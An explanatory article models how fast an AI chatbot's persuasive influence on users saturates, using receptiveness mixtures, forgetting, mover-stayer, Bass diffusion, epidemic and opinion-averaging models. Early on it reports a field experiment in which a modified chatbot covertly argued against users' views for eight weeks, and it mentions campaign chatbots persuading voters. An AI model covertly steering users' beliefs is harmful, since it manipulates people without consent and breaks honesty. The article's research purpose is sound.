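# How quickly an AI system's persuasive influence on its users levels off

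## What it means for an AI system's influence to level off

Talking with an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini sometimes changes a person's beliefs. This influence levels off, or saturates, when further contact with the chatbot changes few or no additional beliefs.

Suppose a chatbot that leans towards one side of a tax question talks with a million people over a year and changes some minds in the first weeks. The number of people it has persuaded could keep rising until December, or it could level off in March at far below a million. Parts of this example have already happened. American campaigns in the 2026 midterm elections used chatbots to exchange texts with voters and sometimes to try to change their minds, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a closer case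 in a field experiment, meaning a randomised study that runs while people use a system in ordinary life. For eight weeks, a modified chatbot covertly argued against some participants' existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up.

### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

A participant reads a statement, rates their agreement with it from 0 to 100, talks with the chatbot, and then rates it again. The change between the two ratings doesn't isolate the chatbot's persuasive effect, because opinions vary a little from one rating to the next and some people reconsider a policy just because a survey made them think about it. Researchers therefore randomly assign people either to the persuading chatbot or to a control group that has no persuasive conversation, and compare the two groups afterwards. Because assignment is random, the groups should differ on average only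 in the conversation.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used this design with British adults. It also adjusted the comparison for each person's starting view, which removes much of the noise caused by people's initial disagreements. What the control group does also matters. If its members do nothing, the groups differ both in exposure to persuasion and in whether they spent several minutes chatting with an AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gave its control group a chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic.

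Suppose 500 people talk with the tax chatbot and 500 form the control group. Both groups start with an average agreement of 44. Afterwards the chatbot group averages 56 and the control group averages 46. The chatbot group moved 12 points, but the control group moved 2 points without any persuasion, so the persuasive effect is 56 − 46 = 10 points. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, compares a shift of about 10 points to a drinker arriving at a bar slightly against beer and leaving indifferent to it, still preferring wine.

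The arithmetic needs one more step when the chatbot argues against whatever each person happens to believe. Some people should then move up the scale and others down, and a plain average would cancel them out. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, multiply each person's change by a sign:

(belief after − belief before) × s

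Here s is +1 if the chatbot argued for the statement and −1 if it argued against it. A positive result always means movement toward the position the chatbot argued for.

Studies also differ in their scales. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined experiments that used five-point scales, 101-point scales and yes/no outcomes. To make such results comparable, researchers usually divide the difference between the groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. If answers to the tax question have a standard deviation of 25 points, the 10-point effect is 0.4 standard deviations. Statisticians call this ratio Cohen's d, or Hedges' g after correcting it for small samples. Researchers can also sort the answers into support and non-support and compare the shares. *A Framework to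 Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) did this with five-point answers, and Kalla reports his results both in standard deviations and in percentage points of support.

The same average shift can result from different numbers of people changing sides. Suppose everyone in the control group finishes at 46. If everyone in the chatbot group finishes at 56, the persuasive effect is 10 points and all of them have crossed the midpoint into agreement. If three quarters of the chatbot group finish at 46 and the rest at 86, the average is still 56 and the effect is still 10 points, but only a quarter have crossed.

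This matters for the million users because the question about them concerns reach, the share of a population whose beliefs the AI system has changed at a given time, whereas most experiments report average effects. It also affects what a second conversation might do. If everyone's beliefs have changed a little, a second conversation might change them a little more, but if a quarter of the people have changed their beliefs a lot and the others not at all, there may be nobody left to persuade.

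### Four curves that go by the same name

"Saturation" can describe at least four different curves, and a flat stretch in one of them need not imply a flat stretch in another.

One curve plots influence against dose, which is how much persuasion a single conversation contains. Researchers measure dose in turns (a message from the person plus the chatbot's reply) or in factual claims. Ratings taken only before and after a conversation give just the two ends of this curve, so Moore and colleagues asked participants after every chatbot message how much they agreed, which yields a separate line for each person.

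The choice of axis can mislead readers about whether influence levels off. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) plot persuasive effect against the number of fact-checkable claims, with the number of claims on a logarithmic axis. A straight line on such a plot means that every doubling adds the same amount, so going from 10 claims to 20 adds as much as going from 20 to 40. Each extra claim adds less than the one before it, but the total keeps rising. People easily mistake these diminishing returns for saturation.

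The vertical axis also calls for caution. *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of language models (the software behind chatbots) as persuaders, uses "saturate" for scores that stop improving within a six-turn dialogue. A judge model assigns those scores after reading the conversation so far, so the curve shows the model's ratings rather than what a person reports believing.

A different curve plots one person's belief against exposure, meaning how many separate conversations they have had with the system about an issue and over what period. Researchers have studied repeated exposure for longer with partisan news than with chatbots. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) separate persistence (how much of an effect survives until later) from accumulation (how much a further exposure adds), and they point out that an experiment with one exposure and an immediate questionnaire can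 measure neither. They also list reasons to expect limited accumulation. People who have met an argument before may already have made most of their change in belief, a repeated argument may be redundant, and opposing arguments heard in between may undo the first effect. All of these could apply to a chatbot, although a chatbot, unlike a news article, can vary its arguments from one conversation to the next.

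The curve of reach over time for a whole population of users can look quite different from the curve for one person. If the tax chatbot has no further effect on anyone after their third conversation, reach could still climb all year because new people keep arriving for their first. Conversely, regular users may drift a point further each month while the number who have crossed from opposition to support stays the same.

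Finally, some researchers plot influence against the persuading model's capability. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues plotted persuasive effect against the amount of computation used to train each model, again on a logarithmic axis. If this curve went flat, more capable models would be no more persuasive than their predecessors, but any one model might still have more people it could persuade.

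The question about the million users concerns repeated conversations with the same person and reach across a population over time. The other two curves affect the answer less directly. The shape of a single conversation determines how far it can move a user, and if most of the movement comes in the opening turns, many short conversations may do as much as a few long ones. Capability affects the level at which reach settles. If a company replaced its model in July with a more persuasive one, reach that had been flat since April could start rising again, so a plateau for one version may not hold for the next.

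### Five reasons for a curve to go flat

Suppose the tax chatbot's count levels off at 250,000 of the million people. At least five causes, alone or together, could produce that plateau, and they have different implications for the other 750,000.

*The chatbot has used up its receptive users.* Receptive users are people with a higher than average chance of changing a given belief after contact with the AI system. If about 250,000 users were open to its case on tax and the others were not, the chatbot persuades the easy cases early and then runs out. More conversations with the same people would achieve little, and reach would grow again only with new users or new arguments. Receptiveness also belongs to a particular belief, so someone immovable on tax may be quite movable on housing. (How such a mixed audience bends the curve is a matter of simple mathematics, which the next section sets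 out.)

*People have reached the top of the scale.* A person who already marks 95 out of 100 can move up by only 5 points. This is a ceiling effect, in which the measuring scale itself causes the flattening. A count of supporters has a ceiling too, because nobody can win over a person who already agreed. To guard against this problem in their 2025 work, Hackenburg and colleagues chose issues with moderate initial support for one set of conversations. Such a plateau implies very little about the limits of the chatbot, because people at the top of the scale may still be growing more certain, or readier to act on their view, in ways the questionnaire can't record.

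*Decay balances new persuasion.* People drift back towards their old view, or hear the other side. Retention is the share of an immediate persuasive effect that remains at a later date, and when it is low the chatbot has to keep winning the same ground again. Suppose that each week it persuades 2% of those who do not currently hold its view, while 6% of those it has persuaded revert. Reach settles where the two flows match:

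2% ÷ (2% + 6%) = 25%

At that point, 15,000 people adopt the belief each week and 15,000 drop it. The line is flat even though the chatbot is still persuading people, and the number who have *ever* held the belief because of it keeps rising. None of the 750,000 need be resistant. If the chatbot stopped operating, reach would start to fall at once. An experimenter could use this to rule out a shortage of receptive users whose beliefs had changed permanently, since reach would then stay level.

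*Users have learned to resist.* Learned resistance is a fall in a person's openness to the AI system, caused by experience of it or warnings about it. Hölbling and colleagues summarise one theory behind the idea, the persuasion knowledge model, which holds that people who recognise a message as an attempt to persuade them may resist or reinterpret it. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) suggest that AI persuasion could limit itself if people came to dismiss arguments they recognised as a machine's, though they consider the evidence for this weak so far. In *How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time*, Skurka and Keating (2024) observe that theories of repeated exposure have mostly failed to specify how negative responses to a message develop over time, so it is hard to predict from theory whether resistance should set in after three conversations or thirty.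 Resistance can reduce reach as well as hold it level, and it may spread to subjects the chatbot has never argued about. But people who have grown wary of one chatbot may remain open to the same case from a friend, or from a chatbot with another name.

*Exposure falls.* People stop raising the subject, stop using the chatbot, or never mention tax to it. Chen and colleagues base their analysis on the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between *receiving* a message and *accepting* it. A voter must receive a message before they can accept it. If 5% of the million people ever discuss tax with the chatbot and it persuades 10% of those, it has persuaded 5,000 people. Doubling either percentage would double that number.

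In practice, the first figure can probably vary far more. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while highly persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. Simon also considers winning someone's attention the hard part. One campaign firm told CBS News that its roughly 3 million text messages had led to about 35,000 conversations with voters, or about one for every 85 messages. Survey participants are paid to take part, so nobody has to win their attention first. Hackenburg and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was unclear how far people would keep up such demanding political discussions outside a survey.

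If falling exposure is the cause, the 750,000 people have shown no resistance to the argument, because most of them have never heard it. This kind of plateau could end the same week that advertising, a change to the product or news of a tax bill brought the subject to their attention. Treating it as proof that the public is hard to persuade would be largely mistaken.

### How to state the speed

A curve that levels off usually approaches its final level more and more slowly without ever quite reaching it, so there is no exact time at which it levels off. A practical measure of speed is the half-time, the time the curve takes to cover half the distance from its starting level to its final level. If reach starts at zero and settles at 250,000, the half-time is the time it takes to pass 125,000.

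How quickly an AI system's influence levels off is separate from how much influence it ends up with, so a system whose influence levels off quickly isn't necessarily very persuasive. In the decay example, the gap between current reach and final reach shrinks by 8% a week (the 2% and the 6% together), which gives a half-time of a little over eight weeks. If people revert three times as fast, at 18% a week, the faster loss shortens the half-time to about three weeks, and reach settles at only 100,000.

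When one person talks to an AI system repeatedly, it is natural to measure how quickly its influence levels off in conversations rather than weeks. If half of the eventual change takes four conversations, a user who raises the subject daily gets there in four days, and one who raises it monthly needs four months. In a survey experiment the researcher sets the schedule, so converting the estimate into calendar time also requires knowing how often people raise the subject on their own.

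Estimating a half-time also takes more measurements than most experiments provide. Suppose a study ends after one month of contact and finds an effect of 10 points. The effect may have leveled off at 10 in the first week, or it may be halfway to 20. Telling these apart requires at least one later measurement while contact continues, and more than one if decay or resistance might then reduce the effect.

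## Models of an audience that differs in receptiveness

Simple arithmetic shows how each cause of a plateau would affect the shape of the curve, and how hard it can be to tell the causes apart afterwards. The simplest models treat a belief as either held or not, and leave out influence between people, such as a user repeating the chatbot's argument to a friend.

### An audience of identical people

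Take the tax chatbot's users who start out opposed to its view. Assume that each conversation has the same chance p of persuading any one of them, however many conversations came before, and that anyone it persuades stays persuaded. A user comes out of one conversation unpersuaded with probability 1 − p, and out of n conversations with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the chatbot has persuaded this user by then is therefore

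1 − (1 − p)^n

In a large audience of identical users, the same formula gives the share who have been persuaded. With p at 7.6%, the share is 7.6% after one conversation, 55% after ten and 79% after twenty. The tenth conversation adds 3.7 points, about half as much as the first, because half of the users already agree with the chatbot by then. Its chance of persuading each remaining user is still 7.6%.

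For any p above zero, this curve approaches 100%, and p affects only how fast. The half-time, which is roughly 0.7/p for small p, is about 9 conversations when p is 7.6% and about 69 when p is 1%. Assuming a constant p overstates the influence of a chatbot that repeats its arguments.

### Receptive and reluctant users

Now suppose that 20% of the audience are receptive users, whom each conversation has a 30% chance of persuading, and the other 80% are reluctant users, with a 2% chance. The first conversation persuades 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 2% = 7.6% of the whole audience, the same share as when all users were identical. We therefore can't tell the two audiences apart from the share persuaded after one conversation, although the shares diverge soon afterwards.

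| Conversations | Identical audience persuaded | Mixed audience persuaded | of which receptive | of which reluctant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6% | 7.6% | 6.0% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 32.6% | 24.3% | 16.6% | 7.7% |
| 10 | 54.6% | 34.1% | 19.4% | 14.6% |
| 20 | 79.4% | 46.6% | 20.0% | 26.6% |
| 50 | 98.1% | 70.9% | 20.0% | 50.9% |

In the mixed audience, the tenth conversation adds only 1.6 points because nearly all the receptive users have changed their minds by then. The remaining receptive users make up about 1% of the people still unpersuaded. Another ten conversations add 12 points, nearly all from reluctant users, and the curve still ends at 100% because nobody is immune.

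The mixed curve rises quickly and then slowly, because half of the receptive users change their minds within about two conversations, while it takes about 34 for half of the reluctant users to do so. A researcher who stopped measuring after ten conversations would see a steep rise, then a marked slowdown, and could easily report a plateau at a little above a third of the audience, although the share passes 50% at the twenty-fourth conversation.

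Demographers know this effect well. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) illustrates it with released prisoners, whose rate of reoffending falls over the years. The rate can fall even if each person's risk stays constant. If some are reformed and others incorrigible, the incorrigible return to prison first, so the people still at liberty are increasingly the reformed. The same selection happens among the people the chatbot hasn't yet persuaded. Its success rate with them falls from 7.6% in the first conversation to 2.3% in the tenth, though no individual's chance of being persuaded has changed. Someone who saw only the falling rate might wrongly conclude that users had learned to resist.

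Selection can also make the more persuasive of two chatbots look worse. Vaupel and Yashin show that a population with worse health can appear to have lower death rates in old age, because its frailest members died young. Suppose a rival chatbot persuades receptive users 50% of the time, compared with 30% for the original, and does equally well with reluctant ones. In the fifth conversation, the rival persuades 2.8% of its remaining unpersuaded users, while the original persuades 3.7%, because the rival has already persuaded more of the receptive users. Comparing the share of all users each chatbot has persuaded so far, rather than current success rates, avoids this mistake.

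### People who never move

Some people may have no chance of changing their minds, however long the chatbot keeps trying. Blumen, Kogan and McCarthy developed the mover–stayer model in 1955 to study how workers change jobs. It divides people into movers, who pass between states with fixed probabilities, and stayers, who never leave their initial state. *Statistical inference for a mixture of Markov jump processes* (2021) describes this model as the first application of stochastic processes (models of chance events over time) in the social sciences.

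For persuasion without forgetting, the formula needs only one more number, the share m of movers:

m × (1 − (1 − p)^n)

Here p is the chance that a single conversation persuades a mover. If about 25% of users are movers and p is 30%, the first conversation again persuades 7.6% of the audience. The share reaches 16.6% after three conversations, close to the 17.8% in the mixed audience above. After ten it is 24.6% and has almost stopped rising, while the mixed audience has reached 34%. After twenty, the gap between the two audiences is more than 20 points. Whether reluctant users have a small chance of being persuaded or none therefore matters little in a short study but a great deal over a year of use.

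With a mover–stayer audience, the success rate can also fall while the chatbot is getting better at persuading. Vaupel and Yashin describe a case where 95% of people face a steadily rising risk and 5% are immune. The rate for the whole population first rises and then falls, because eventually almost everyone left is immune. They suggest that this could explain why divorce rates rise and then fall with the length of a marriage, without any "seven-year itch". The success rate of a chatbot that argued better as it learned more about each user could rise and fall in the same way.

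The division into movers and stayers is a strong assumption. *A mover-stayer model with time-dependent stayer fraction* (2025) argues that fixing a person's status at the start is often unrealistic, and lets the proportion of stayers change over time. A voter who has no interest in tax policy in March may become open to argument after losing a job in June. If stayers can become movers, a plateau in reach lasts only until their circumstances change.

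### Adding forgetting

So far anyone the chatbot persuades has stayed persuaded. Go back to the identical audience and let a fraction d of the people who hold the new belief drop it in each period, with one conversation per period. Then

share next period = share now + p × (1 − share now) − d × share now

As in the earlier example with weekly rates of 2% and 6%, the share settles where gains equal losses, at

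p ÷ (p + d)

Subtracting this level from both sides shows that the gap between the current share and the final one is multiplied by 1 − p − d in every period. With p at 7.6% and d at 20%, the share settles near 28%. Each period leaves 72.4% of the gap, so the share covers half the distance in about two periods.

| Forgetting per period (d) | Final persuaded share | Half-time in periods |
|---|---|---|
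| 0% | 100% | 8.8 |
| 5% | 60% | 5.1 |
| 20% | 28% | 2.1 |
| 40% | 16% | 1.1 |

All four audiences gain the same 7.6 points in the first period. When people forget quickly, losses catch up with gains while the share is still small, so influence levels off sooner and at a lower level. With forgetting at 20%, doubling p to 15.2% also shortens the half-time to 1.6 periods, but it raises the final share to 43%.

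Differences in receptiveness lower the plateau further. With the same 20% forgetting rate, the share persuaded levels off at 60% of receptive users and 9% of reluctant users. Together that is 19% of the mixed audience, compared with 28% of the audience of identical users, even though the average chance of persuasion is the same in both. The mixed audience's plateau is lower because receptive users spend much of their time already persuaded, when their high chance of persuasion adds nothing.

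People forget as time passes, but the chatbot can persuade them only during a conversation. If the 20% loss occurs each week and users raise the subject only every four weeks, 59% of persuaded users lapse between conversations, and the same formula gives a final share of about 11% instead of 28%. How often users return to a subject can therefore matter as much as how well the chatbot argues.

The forgetting rate may not be constant, though assuming that it is simplifies the algebra. Coppock (2021), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, reports that the effects of political arguments in survey experiments fall to between a third and a half of their original size after ten days. In the one study where he measured again after thirty days, they had fallen no further. At a constant rate, an effect that halves in ten days would fall to an eighth of its original size by day thirty. (Retention can also be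 much lower. Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 by a later survey.) Coppock's pattern may arise because some people who change their minds lapse within days while others keep the new belief. If so, lasting converts would accumulate with every round of conversations, and reach would slowly rise above the level given by p ÷ (p + d).

### Receiving an argument and accepting it

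The chance p combines Zaller's two steps, receiving an argument and accepting it. The psychologist William McGuire pointed out in the 1960s that the same trait can raise the chance of one step and lower the chance of the other. Someone who follows politics closely will take in more political messages but may also be better at finding fault with them.

A message can be most persuasive among people of middling attention, because the most attentive people receive it most often but are the least likely to accept it. In a hypothetical example, inattentive people receive the message 20% of the time and accept 50% of what they receive, so it persuades 10% of them. People of middling attention receive it 50% of the time and accept 40%, so it persuades 20%. The most attentive receive it 90% of the time but accept only 10%, so it persuades 9%.

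Zaller built this reasoning into an influential theory of public opinion, the receive-accept-sample model. According to the summary in *The RAS Model* (Dobrzynska and Blais, 2005), politically aware people receive more messages and are also better at noticing when one conflicts with their values, so they reject more of the messages that do. The differences shrink when a message is very prominent and familiar, because even inattentive people then receive it and can tell which side it belongs to. In the "sample" step, an interviewer asks for an opinion and the person answers from whatever considerations are on their mind. Recent considerations come to mind more easily, according to a course handout on the theory, *John Zaller's RAS Model*. An answer given straight after a conversation may therefore partly reflect how recent the conversation was.

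*Information, Values, and Opinion* (Zaller, 1991) extended the account to two opposing streams of messages whose relative intensity changes over time. In the forgetting model, d would then partly measure the other side's efforts.

Dobrzynska and Blais tested the theory on the Canadian election of 1988, when the parties fought over a free trade agreement with the United States. They used interviews with 3,609 voters, about 80 on each of the campaign's 47 days. The theory's first step held up well, as 65% of the most politically aware third knew where the parties stood on ties with the United States, compared with 30% of the least aware third. The second step did not hold up, because awareness did not strengthen the link between values and opinion of the agreement among voters who had received the parties' messages. Voters whose values inclined them against the agreement turned away from it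 during the campaign whether they were aware or not, and the estimated fall in support was slightly larger among the least aware.

Dobrzynska and Blais anticipate the objection that this campaign was too loud to be a fair test of Zaller's theory. They answer that the theory defines loudness and familiarity so loosely that almost any result could be made to fit. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) maintains that the core of the model is sound, but he concedes that he had neglected opinions that political leaders cannot easily shape, such as Americans' hatred of taxes. This suggests that the tax chatbot would have trouble changing users' opinions.

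The distinction between receiving a message and accepting it holds despite this dispute, and it affects how experimental results apply to ordinary use. Paid experiments mostly measure acceptance. Suppose half of a chatbot's users bring up politics in 80% of weeks and accept its case 5% of the time, while the other half bring it up in 10% of weeks and accept its case 20% of the time. An experiment on a random sample would find 12.5% acceptance. Multiplying that by the average rate of political discussion, 45%, predicts that the chatbot persuades 5.6% of users a week. The true figure is 3%, because the users who are easier to persuade discuss politics with it less often. If they discussed politics more often than the others, the prediction would be too low.

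### How much people differ

The mixed-audience model assumes a fifteenfold difference between receptive and reluctant users. Coppock's research suggests that the differences are usually much smaller. He argues that persuasion happens "in parallel", meaning that groups who disagree about a policy move in the same direction, by about the same amount, when they read the same argument. He regards the strict version, in which everyone responds identically, as easy to disprove. He firmly defends a weaker version, that arguments do not backfire by pushing their opponents further away. Zaller's model allows for such backfiring, and Coppock counts this against it.

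In one of Coppock's experiments, people read a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax and then rated the idea from 1 to 7. In a sample of 860 online workers, the article moved Republicans by 1.13 points and Democrats by 0.54. Among 518 policy professionals, the figures were 0.52 and 0.29. Coppock calls these differences mild, and for the shape of a saturation curve he is right, even though one group moved about twice as far as the other. If half of an audience were twice as persuadable as the other half, with the average chance of persuasion per conversation still at 7.6%, ten conversations would persuade 53% of the audience, compared with 55% if everyone were equally persuadable.

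Larger collections of experiments support his conclusion. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) compared subgroups across 27 experiments and their replications, with 101,745 survey responses, and found similar effects in the great majority of cases. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 campaign advertisements on 34,000 people and found small effects regardless of context. There is less evidence for AI. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations and about 600 participants, found no significant difference in persuasion by gender or age, though a study of that size could miss a moderate one.

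These comparisons are all between groups that a researcher can label in advance, so they don't rule out large differences within each group. If 20% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats were receptive to an argument, and everyone else in both parties was reluctant, the two parties would show the same average effect. Coppock would be correct about the parties, but the curve would still bend as sharply as in the table above. An ordinary experiment can't directly show whether such differences exist, because each participant either talks with the persuading chatbot or doesn't, and nobody can observe what the same person would have believed in the other case.

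Some traits more closely tied to reasoning do affect how easily people are persuaded. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 puzzles about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer. People who enjoy effortful thinking (a trait called need for cognition) were the best at resisting persuasion. In the experiment that compared AI with human advisers, each extra 10 points of initial confidence in an answer cut the odds of persuasion by about a fifth.

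But the same person can be confident about one puzzle and guess at the next. Jones and colleagues also found that an adviser's record in earlier conversations could change how readily people followed its advice, provided they had learned the right answers in between. Both findings fit a model in which the chance of persuasion varies from belief to belief and changes with experience better than one in which some people are always receptive and others never are.

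### Why the curve alone cannot identify its cause

The forgetting model and the mover–stayer model can produce exactly the same curve. Starting from zero, the persuaded share in the forgetting model after n periods is

p ÷ (p + d) × (1 − (1 − p − d)^n)

This is the mover–stayer formula with different labels. The total number of people persuaded can follow the same line in two different audiences. In the first, every conversation has a 7.6% chance of persuading anyone, and 20% of the persuaded lapse each period. In the second, about 28% of people are movers, each conversation has about a 28% chance of persuading them, and nobody lapses. Measuring the total more often or more precisely would not show which audience produced it.

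Learned resistance can produce the same curve for the total persuaded as both of these models. In one example, people are identical and never forget, but they grow warier with each conversation, so the chance of persuading those who still disagree falls from 7.6% in the first conversation to 5.9% in the second and 0.6% by the tenth.

Following the same individuals over time distinguishes the forgetting audience from the other two, but not those two from each other. At the tenth measurement, about 26% of people hold the belief in all three audiences. In the forgetting audience, 55% have held it at some point, and people adopt and abandon it in every period, whereas nobody in the other two has abandoned it. A study of turnover also needs a control group to show how many people would have switched sides anyway. Even in the control group of *The AI's Poker Face*, where opinions were very stable,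 the ratings before and after correlated at 0.94 rather than 1.

Tracking users' beliefs over time cannot show whether persuasion levels off because the receptive users have already been persuaded or because users have learned to resist, since in both cases some people change once and the rest never do. Testing a new topic might distinguish the two. Researchers could randomly assign people to ten conversations with a chatbot about tax or to none, then give everyone a first conversation with it about housing. If the tax conversations had taught people to distrust the chatbot in general, that group would be harder to persuade about housing. If they had only persuaded the people who were open to its case on tax, the two groups should respond alike.

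Researchers have begun to publish data that follow individuals over several conversations. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) covers 770 Italian adults who each had four weekly conversations with one AI model about one topic, either climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation. After every session, participants reported how far the conversation had changed their opinion and how firmly they still held their original arguments. The dataset links these answers to personality, need for cognition and trust in AI. Researchers can use it to check whether the same people report change every week or different people report it in different weeks.

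The data are less suited to measuring forgetting. Participants rated how much they had changed instead of stating their belief before and after, and all of them talked with an AI, so there is no control group to show how much beliefs ordinarily drift. The records also cover only people who stayed to the end. Of 2,644 who registered, 814 completed all four sessions, and 770 of those passed the quality checks. If people who disliked arguing with a chatbot left sooner, those who remained would look more receptive than the group that started.

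## Models of belief spreading from person to person

When the tax chatbot persuades someone, that person may repeat the argument to friends who have never used it. The total number of people persuaded then depends on how often people repeat the argument as well as on how well the chatbot argues. Because each newly persuaded person may persuade others, the curve of that total over time can have a completely different shape.

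### Converts who talk

Frank Bass published the best-known model of this process in 1969, to forecast how quickly households would buy new products such as colour televisions. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026), a survey of the models descended from it, presents it as a mathematical version of Everett Rogers's theory of how innovations spread. If F is the share of potential buyers who have already bought, its rate of growth is

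dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

People who have not yet bought, 1 − F, feel a constant pressure p from outside sources such as advertising, and a pressure qF from earlier buyers, which grows as more people buy. For the tax chatbot, F is the share of the audience who accept its view. The chatbot is the outside source, so p is the rate at which it persuades people directly, and q is how strongly people influence each other by talking.

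Suppose p is 1% a week and q is 20% a week.

| Week | Chatbot alone (q = 0) | Chatbot and talk |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 8.1% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 25.4% |
| 15 | 13.9% | 51.5% |
| 20 | 18.1% | 75.8% |
| 30 | 25.9% | 96.3% |

Without talk, growth is fastest at the start and slows from then on, like the curves in the previous section. With talk, the curve is S-shaped. It rises slowly while there are few converts, then steeply, and flattens when few people remain to convert. Growth is fastest at time

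ln(q/p) ÷ (p + q) = ln(20) ÷ 0.21 ≈ 14 weeks

when the share is 47.5% and rising by 5.5 points a week, compared with 1 point a week at the start. A company that checked its figures in week ten would see growth still speeding up, with no hint that it would be nearly over by week thirty.

Over the whole process, the chatbot directly persuades a share of these converts equal to (p/q) × ln(1 + q/p), or 15%. The other 85% hear the argument from somebody else, so they would not appear in the chatbot's records.

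Researchers have estimated p and q many times from sales figures. Mahajan, Muller and Bass reported in 1995 that the averages for new products were about 0.03 and 0.38 a year. With those values, growth is fastest a little over six years after launch. Beliefs about tax may spread quite differently from television purchases. Both values in the chatbot example are assumptions. An experiment with the chatbot could help to estimate p, but estimating q would also require following the participants' friends.

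Albert Bemmaor showed in 1994 that the S-curve can arise among people who never influence one another, if they differ in how ready they are to adopt and become readier with time. Even a perfect fit to the curve would therefore not prove that people had persuaded each other.

The Bass model is also better suited to estimating speed than the final level, because when p and q are positive, F always approaches 100% of the potential audience, and the modeller has to supply the size of that audience. This changes if q is negative, which Moldovan and Goldenberg used in 2004 to represent bad word of mouth. If converts to the chatbot's view put other people off, with p at 1% and q at −4%, growth stops at 25% of the audience, where the two effects cancel. The earlier examples reached the same plateau, 250,000 users in a million, by other means.

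### Spread that dies out

Bass's buyers go on influencing others forever. Epidemic models drop this assumption by dividing people into those who have not caught something (S), those who are passing it on (I) and those who have stopped (R). *Analysis and Insights for Myths Circulating on Twitter During the COVID-19 Pandemic* applies the standard equations to false stories:

dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

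dR/dt = γI

Here β is the rate at which one active spreader would win people over if nobody had heard the story yet, and γ is the rate at which spreaders stop. In that study, people stop because they realise the story is a myth. Somebody who has adopted the chatbot's view on tax might still hold it but stop spreading it because the subject has become boring.

At the start almost everyone is in S, so the number of spreaders grows only if β is greater than γ. Epidemiologists express this with the basic reproduction number, R0 = β/γ, which is the average number of people one early spreader persuades. If a spreader persuades someone every two weeks and keeps talking for three weeks, R0 is 1.5. If R0 is below 1, each chain of persuasion dies out.

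The equations also give the final share of the audience reached, z. Dividing the first by the third shows that S falls by a proportion R0 for each small addition to R. When the spread is over nobody is in I, so everyone reached is in R, and (if the spread began with very few people)

1 − z = e^(−R0 × z)

This gives a final reach of 31% when R0 is 1.2, 58% at 1.5, 80% at 2, and 94% at 3. So when R0 is 1.5, 42% of people never adopt the belief, even though they were as easy to persuade as the rest. In that case, the number of active spreaders starts to fall once a third of the audience has adopted the belief, because so many people already agree that each spreader persuades fewer than one new person on average before stopping.

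A chatbot that keeps arguing can reach people whom word of mouth has missed. Word of mouth also adds to the chatbot's reach when R0 is below 1. If the chatbot persuades 50,000 people and R0 is 0.5, those people persuade about 25,000 others, who persuade 12,500, and so on to a total of about 100,000. While most of the audience is still unpersuaded, the total is the number of people the chatbot persuades directly multiplied by 1/(1 − R0). Reach stops growing soon after the chatbot stops if R0 is below 1, but if R0 is above 1, the belief can keep spreading without the chatbot once it has started.

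Cinelli, Quattrociocchi and colleagues (2020), in *The COVID-19 social media infodemic*, estimated R0 for information about the virus on Twitter, Instagram, YouTube, Reddit and Gab. They found no difference in how information from reliable and questionable sources spread. Their data record real people's posts and reactions, but someone can share a claim without believing it, or believe it and never post, so these R0 values do not carry over to belief.

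### Opinions that move by degrees

The models so far describe the number of converts, but experiments usually measure opinions on a scale. Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974 that people repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions around them. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added a weight that each person keeps on their first opinion. In the notation of *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks* (2026), DeGroot's model is the special case in which this weight is zero.

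Suppose everyone starts at 40 on the tax question, and the chatbot argues for 80 and carries 10% of the weight. If people keep 60% on their first opinion and give 30% to their peers, then after each round of conversations

new opinion = 0.6 × 40 + 0.3 × peers' opinion + 0.1 × 80

The average rises from 40 to 44, then 45.2, then 45.6, and settles at about 46. If people have no anchor and give 90% of the weight to their peers, the average again reaches 44 after the first round, but it rises to 47.6 after the second and 66 after the tenth, and everyone eventually ends at 80. A single-round experiment would therefore measure the same 4-point effect in both populations, even though influence levels off at about 6 points in one and 40 in the other.

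Because everyone started at the same place, the final level depends only on how the anchor compares with the chatbot's weight:

(anchor × first opinion + chatbot's weight × its position) ÷ (anchor + chatbot's weight)

Even an anchor of 1% would hold people at 76 instead of 80. If the chatbot shuts down after ten rounds and people transfer its weight to their peers, the anchored population drifts back to 40, while the unanchored one stays at 66.

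Peer influence can lead researchers to underestimate the chatbot's effect. Suppose only half of the people use the chatbot, non-users shift the chatbot's 10% weight to their peers, and everybody mixes evenly. With the 60% anchor, users settle at 44.9 and non-users at 41.2. Comparing the two groups would show an effect of 3.7 points, although the chatbot has moved its users by 4.9, because it has also moved non-users through their peers. With no anchor, both groups end at 80 and the comparison shows no effect. The problem is small when participants are strangers scattered across a country, but it could be serious in a study of one school or workplace.

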